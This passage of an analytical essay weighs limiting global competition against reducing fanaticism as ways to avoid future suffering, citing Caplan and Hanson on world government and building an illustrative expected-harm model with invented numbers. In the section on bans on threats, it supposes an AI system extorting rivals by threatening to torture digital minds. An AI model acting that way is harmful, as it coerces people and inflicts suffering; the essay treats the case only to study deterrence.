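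A temporary limit carries less of this danger, because people can let it expire if it works badly. Rivals who don't trust each other also sacrifice less, since each gives up an advantage for a few years rather than forever. For both reasons, a binding pause or speed limit seems much more achievable than a permanent end to competition, even though nobody has yet negotiated one.

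## How the better choice changes with the strength of selection

A permanent end to competition would preserve the values of whoever held power at the time. If something had frozen the world's regimes in early 1942, Nazi Germany would have kept most of Europe and Stalin would have kept the Soviet Union. The same freeze fifty years later would have protected far more democracies. The benefit of ending competition therefore depends on how fanatical the people in power are, which work on political culture tries to change. It also depends on how long a regime can last without rivals.

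### A totalitarian state without rivals

The worst regimes of the twentieth century collapsed or softened fairly quickly. Hitler's Reich fell after less than thirteen years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao died. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) considers whether a future regime could last longer. Totalitarian regimes are no great danger to the distant future if they always soften or collapse this quickly, but if the early ones were just unlucky, their successors could learn from their mistakes.

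In excerpts he posted on the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that the main difficulty is succession. A founder who believes in the cause eventually dies, and the next leaders may believe in it less. The regime could shield them from foreign ideas to try to keep them loyal, but as long as freer countries exist, a ruling class that knows little about them will fall dangerously far behind. If the regime instead lets its future leaders learn from abroad, they may lose their faith.

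A totalitarian world state wouldn't face this dilemma, because it would have no rivals to fall behind. Caplan therefore sees movement towards world government as the main political danger, and anything that helps solve the succession problem as the main technological danger. Assadi lists indefinite life extension among the technologies that could help humanity choose its future, since leaders could then stay in office for ever, whereas Caplan would see it as a warning sign.

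North Korea fits this argument only partly. As Caplan would predict, it has fallen behind South Korea, whose people are now more than twenty times wealthier. But its ruling family has still passed on power twice, and the regime has survived by closing its borders and building nuclear weapons. Rivals may therefore weaken a totalitarian regime without ending it.

Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand at 5%, which he called a guess when he quoted it on Econlib (2008). The figure covers both the formation of a world government and its turning totalitarian, so it understates the danger of a world government that already exists. For example, if the chance of a lasting world government is 20%, the 5% figure implies that a quarter of such governments would be totalitarian.

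He also warned that exaggerated fears of other catastrophes could become the excuse for world government. People who worry about s-risks should probably take this warning seriously, because they fear outcomes bad enough to justify almost any precaution.

One reader of the 2005 post objected that a world government would have no foreign enemies, which dictators often use as an excuse for seizing extra powers. That might help a little, but dictators can also use supposed traitors at home as an excuse, as Stalin did. A carefully designed constitution could also divide power among the government's institutions. Another reader answered that governments already ignore their constitutions, and would do so more readily if their subjects had no way to leave. Writing for the Cato Institute, Ilya Somin similarly argues that people harmed by a world government couldn't "vote with their feet" against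 it.

### Decay without rivals

Robin Hanson raises the opposite possibility in *Will World Government Rot?*. Many complex systems get worse with age. Adding features to large software usually makes its parts more dependent on one another, so each later change takes more work, until it becomes easier to start again. Legal systems also grow more tangled, although a ruler occasionally simplifies one, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Older companies tend to grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall.

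Other systems renew themselves. Life on Earth keeps spreading into new environments even though individual organisms die, and industries with many different companies keep innovating even though individual companies stagnate. Hanson leaves open whether a world government might resemble a single ageing company more than an open industry, and asks whether a very simple, modular government might avoid the problem. He later added a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that premodern states became more fragile with age.

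Even a small yearly risk of collapse would matter over long periods. A world government with a 0.5% chance of collapsing each year would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years. With a yearly chance of 0.1%, it would have a 37% chance. After a collapse, competition would resume, and selection would again act on whatever values people then held.

But most of the systems in Hanson's examples end because something better replaces them. A company replaces its old software with a new program, and customers leave a sluggish company for a livelier one. A world government would have no replacement waiting, so it might decay for centuries without falling. Its subjects could then live under a regime both cruel and incompetent. Caplan and Hanson could both be right, since a government can stay in power while getting worse at everything else.

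Hanson later wrote in *Beware Competent World Govt* that he had overlooked the most worrying scenario, a capable world government with bad values. He had imagined a government that chose its policies through futarchy, his proposal for using betting markets to predict which policies would best achieve an agreed goal. Such a government might avoid collapse because collapse would defeat its goal. But if the goal were terrible, better decisions would make the outcome worse.

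*Dangers of Competent Governance* extends this concern to smaller territories. Weak government may be one reason cultures competed in the past, and that competition weeded out the ones that worked badly. Better-run places could survive with less competition, so their cultures could drift further, for better or worse. If AI makes governments much more competent, decay looks like a poor safeguard against tyranny. That gives anyone who wants to end competition more reason to care about the values of whoever is in charge.

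### Fanatics behind strong defences

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that a fanatical regime could last indefinitely even if it controlled only a small part of a world with several powers. It cites a forecast from Metaculus, a prediction platform, that gives a 74% chance of such a world after transformative AI. AI surveillance could crush opposition at home, and a dictator could rule forever through life extension or a digital copy of their brain.

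Other powers might be unable to stop them. North Korea has an economy of only about $30 billion, yet it gets away with terrible abuses partly because it could do enormous damage to anyone who intervened. Technology or the distances of space could give future regimes an even stronger defensive advantage.

Outsiders might also be unwilling to intervene, because they may believe in national sovereignty, fear that intervention would look like colonialism, or doubt that digital minds can suffer. Governments also tolerate or help fanatics they need against someone else, as the Allies did with Stalin. Competition can therefore shelter fanatics too, because a state busy with a dangerous rival has less attention for the crimes of a minor one.

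These arguments undermine the hope that free countries will always wear down totalitarian ones. Caplan's dilemma depends on falling behind being dangerous. If even a poor and backward regime could defend itself, it could isolate its future leaders from foreign ideas and accept the loss of wealth. A strong defensive advantage could give a small tyranny much the same security that Caplan fears a world state would have.

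A world state would control everyone, whereas strong defences would protect moderate societies as well as fanatical ones. People who could leave a fanatical territory would then have somewhere to go, though this would do little for its prisoners.

### Bans on torture and on threats

A narrower agreement could leave most competition alone and forbid only its worst results. Althaus and his co-authors propose writing a ban on deliberately inflicting extreme suffering into the founding charter of a world with superintelligent AI. They see a conflict between two ways of sharing power. If each group fully controls its own territory, fanatics can do whatever they like there. If everyone votes on shared decisions, fanatics have less freedom but may gain influence over everyone else. The ban would let groups govern themselves in nearly every other respect.

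Most states would give up little by accepting such a treaty, which should make them more willing to sign it, but they might be much less willing to enforce it. Most countries have joined the UN Convention against Torture, adopted in 1984, yet many of them still torture prisoners. Governments that want to torture people are also the least likely to admit inspectors.

The wording of a ban also matters. A ban on deliberate cruelty might not cover a company whose training methods hurt digital minds as a side effect. A broader ban would prevent more incidental suffering, but it might reduce many companies' profits, which would give their governments more reason to resist it.

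A ban on threats to cause suffering would work differently, because the victims could do part of the enforcement themselves. The AI system that demands 2 units from each of twenty rivals spends 10 units on torture for every rival that refuses. If three refuse, it still gains, because it collects 34 units and spends 30. If four refuse, it collects 32 and spends 40, so four rivals who could be trusted always to refuse would make the threat unprofitable.

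Such a pact would be hard to keep, since each member would be tempted to give in once its own people or digital minds were in danger. The system could also leave the members alone and threaten everyone else. The pact would deter only those who threaten others for gain. Fanatics who want the victims to suffer might carry out the threat even if doing so left them worse off.

Some enforcement would still have to come from outside. According to Assadi, a global organization that could impose its decisions directly would be a world government. A body strong enough to stop torture everywhere could therefore bring back the danger Caplan describes. It would need to monitor powerful computers, and the same access would let it search for dissidents.

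However, the line between a world government and a strong agreement isn't sharp. Assadi is unsure whether the United States counted as one state or many between 1781 and 1789, when the Articles of Confederation left most power with its members. A worldwide confederation could give a central body authority over torture and very little else. The members could keep their own armies and fund the body only for short periods, so that it would need their continued support. But a weaker body could do less against a well-defended regime.

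Another option is to build the ban into powerful AI systems. Developers could train their systems to refuse to take part in torture, and states could make access to advanced chips conditional on inspections. This would have to happen before anyone's position was secure, while outsiders could still withhold something a would-be torturer needed. Once fanatics had their own chips, AI and strong defences, other countries would have little left to offer them or threaten them with.

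### A model of the choice

The model below is only an illustration. Its numbers are invented, and it doesn't come from the literature. It uses five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that competition never ends.
- *f* is the chance that fanatics hold control at the start, when powerful AI arrives.
- *w* is the share of that control that survives competition.
- *H* is the harm under fanatics.
- *C* is the harm from competition itself.

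If competition ends, whoever is in control stays there, so the expected harm is *fH*. If it never ends, the world suffers the harm from competition plus whatever the remaining fanatics do, which comes to *C* + *wfH*. Weighting the two cases by their chances gives the total expected harm:

*D* = (1 − *p*)*fH* + *p*(*C* + *wfH*)

To see what moderating culture achieves, collect the terms that contain *f*:

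*D* = *fH*[1 − *p*(1 − *w*)] + *pC*

Cutting *f* by one unit therefore saves *H*[1 − *p*(1 − *w*)]. The bracketed term is the share of fanatical control that lasts on average. If competition is unlikely to continue, or wouldn't weaken fanatics much, nearly all of their control lasts, so moderation is very valuable.

To see what limiting competition achieves, collect the terms that contain *p* instead:

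*D* = *fH* + *p*[*C* − (1 − *w*)*fH*]

Each unit cut from *p* reduces harm by *C* − (1 − *w*)*fH*. Ending competition removes the harm *C*, but it also lets fanatics keep power they would otherwise have lost.

Suppose *H* = 100, *C* = 10, *f* = 0.05, *p* = 0.8 and *w* = 0.1. The expected harm is then 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 10.5 = 9.4. Cutting *f* by one percentage point, from 5% to 4%, lowers it by 0.28. Cutting *p* by one point, from 80% to 79%, lowers it by 0.055. Moderating culture therefore reduces expected harm about five times as much per point, even though most of that harm comes from competition.

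If competition causes more harm, cutting *p* becomes the better choice. With *C* = 40, a one-point cut in *p* saves 0.355, while a one-point cut in *f* still saves 0.28.

Stronger selection means that competition is more likely to continue, that less fanatical control survives it, or both. The next table keeps *H* at 100 and *f* at 0.05, and changes *p* and *w* together:

| Selection | *p* | *w* | Saved by cutting *f* one point | Saved by cutting *p* one point if *C* = 10 | Saved by cutting *p* one point if *C* = 40 |
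|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.095 | 0.395 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.375 |
| Strong | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.055 | 0.355 |
| Very strong | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.069 | 0.051 | 0.351 |
| Almost total | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The value of moderating culture falls steeply as selection grows stronger. The value of limiting competition falls slightly, because stronger selection also removes more fanatics. If competition does fairly little harm, moderation remains the better choice until selection is almost total. If competition does a lot of harm, limiting it becomes the better choice somewhere between moderate and strong selection.

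Competition might do more harm as selection gets stronger, because strong selection gives actors less freedom to avoid profitable cruelty. Someone who believes this should move from the *C* = 10 column towards the *C* = 40 column as they read down the table, and would switch to limiting competition sooner.

### When ending competition adds harm

The second formula can become negative, which means that cutting *p* adds harm. With *f* = 0.2 and *C* = 10, cutting *p* by one point adds 0.08 units of harm. In this case, fanatics are so likely to be in control that the world does better if competition continues and wears them down.

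With *H* = 100 and *w* = 0.1, this happens whenever *f* is above 11% for *C* = 10, or above 44% for *C* = 40. Nobody knows the value of *f*. Today's fanatical regimes have tiny economies, and individual fanatics are far more numerous, but neither fact shows how likely fanatics are to control powerful AI.

The order of the two strategies can therefore matter. If *f* = 0.2 and *C* = 10, a treaty that lowers *p* from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the expected harm from 13.6 to 16. If cultural work had first reduced *f* to 0.05, the same treaty would have lowered the harm from 9.4 to 7.75. Success in moderating culture thus makes it more worthwhile to limit competition. Limiting competition also makes it more worthwhile to moderate culture, because a less fanatical culture does more good if its effects last.

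This weakens the argument for first building a shield against competition and later improving the society behind it. If the shield is permanent, the people behind it may not allow any improvement. The argument works better for agreements that can be changed later, such as a limit on competition that expires unless the members renew it.

A ban on torture could avoid this problem by reducing *H*, the harm that fanatics could do. If it halved *H* from 100 to 50, the expected harm in the original example would fall from 9.4 to 8.7, and the level of *f* above which ending competition does harm would rise from 11% to 22%. A ban on threats could also reduce *C*, and lowering *C* from 10 to 8 would reduce the expected harm by another 1.6 units. These gains would depend on enforcing the bans against the people most determined to break them.

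### If competition never ends

In the extreme case, *p* is 1 and *w* is 0, meaning that competition is certain to continue and none of the fanatics' original control survives it. The expected harm is then *C*, so changing *f* has no direct value. Even making today's culture much more tolerant would not affect the distant future, at least not through the values people passed on.

Moderation could still help indirectly. Fanatics make wars more likely and agreements harder to reach, so a less fanatical world might have a better chance of ending competition. If cutting *f* from 5% to 4% also lowered *p* from 100% to 99.5%, the expected harm would fall by 0.03 with *C* at 10, and by 0.18 with *C* at 40. Both gains are small, but people who expect very strong selection would have little other reason to work on culture.

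The indirect effect doesn't always help. If *f* started at 20% and fell to 19%, with the same change in *p* and *C* = 10, the expected harm would rise by 0.045. The agreement would be a little more likely, but it would still have a considerable chance of protecting fanatics.

Fanatics might also do better under competition than assumed here. They have often lost long contests, but their ruthlessness could help them in some, and patient fanatics might wait until the contest was over. If competition increased their control by 50%, *w* would be 1.5. In the original example, cutting *f* by one point would then save 1.4 units, and cutting *p* by one point would save 0.125. Both strategies would become more valuable, but the value of moderation would increase more.

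### What a point costs

The savings per point don't show where a donor should give, because a point of one variable may be much easier to achieve than a point of the other. In the original example, cutting *p* is better value only if a point of *p* costs less than about a fifth as much as a point of *f*. With *C* = 40, cutting *p* is better value only if a point of *p* costs less than about 1.27 times as much as a point of *f*.

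Comparing the options by percentage point can also be misleading. Cutting *f* from 5% to 4% removes a fifth of the chance that fanatics hold control, whereas cutting *p* from 80% to 79% removes only an eightieth of the chance that competition never ends. If the same effort could reduce either chance by a tenth of its starting value, it would take half a point off *f*, which saves 0.14 units, or eight points off *p*, which saves 0.44. Limiting competition would then be the better choice, even though reducing fanaticism saves more per percentage point.

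Neither way of comparing them is obviously right. The formulas give only the benefit per point of change, so a donor would also need to know how far a particular programme could move each chance, and good estimates don't exist. The effects of brief treatments for hostility fade quickly, electoral reform is slow, and permanently ending competition would require enforcement that nobody has yet achieved.

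### What the model leaves out

The model is too optimistic in assuming that moderate people would cause no harm if they controlled a world without competition. Tomasik expects some suffering even when people choose their future freely. If moderate people in control still caused 5 units of harm, cutting *p* by one point in the original example would prevent only 0.0075 units instead of 0.055. Cutting *f* would prevent 0.27, almost as much as before. A donor who wants to limit competition therefore has a strong reason to care about how moderate people treat digital minds. Efforts to reduce fanaticism don't necessarily change that treatment.

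It also uses the same *f* however competition ends, although a conqueror and a group of states that agreed on a treaty would probably have very different values. Assadi notes that followers of several faiths and ideologies, from medieval Christians to Marxist-Leninists, have dreamed of a single world state based on their beliefs. If a conqueror had a 30% chance of being a fanatic, the expected harm after a conquest would be 30, compared with 10.5 if competition continued. If the founders of a voluntary union had only a 2% chance, it would be 2. Donors should therefore ask who would run the arrangement they are supporting, as well as whether it would end competition.

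The model also leaves out timing. In it, competition either ends at the start or never ends, but it could also end after several centuries. By then, competition would have changed who was in control, and new fanatical movements could have appeared. Even a secure regime's values could change unless its rulers had some way to prevent it. A cultural gain might also arrive too late to affect who controls the first powerful AI, in which case it wouldn't reduce *f*.

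Finally, the model treats control as all or nothing. Suppose instead that strong defences divided the future among twenty equal territories, each with an independent 5% chance of being fanatical. If harm were proportional to territory, the average harm would be the same as with a 5% chance that fanatics controlled everything. The very worst outcome would be much less likely, but the chance of at least one fanatical territory would rise from 5% to 64%, and its neighbours couldn't reach the people suffering there.
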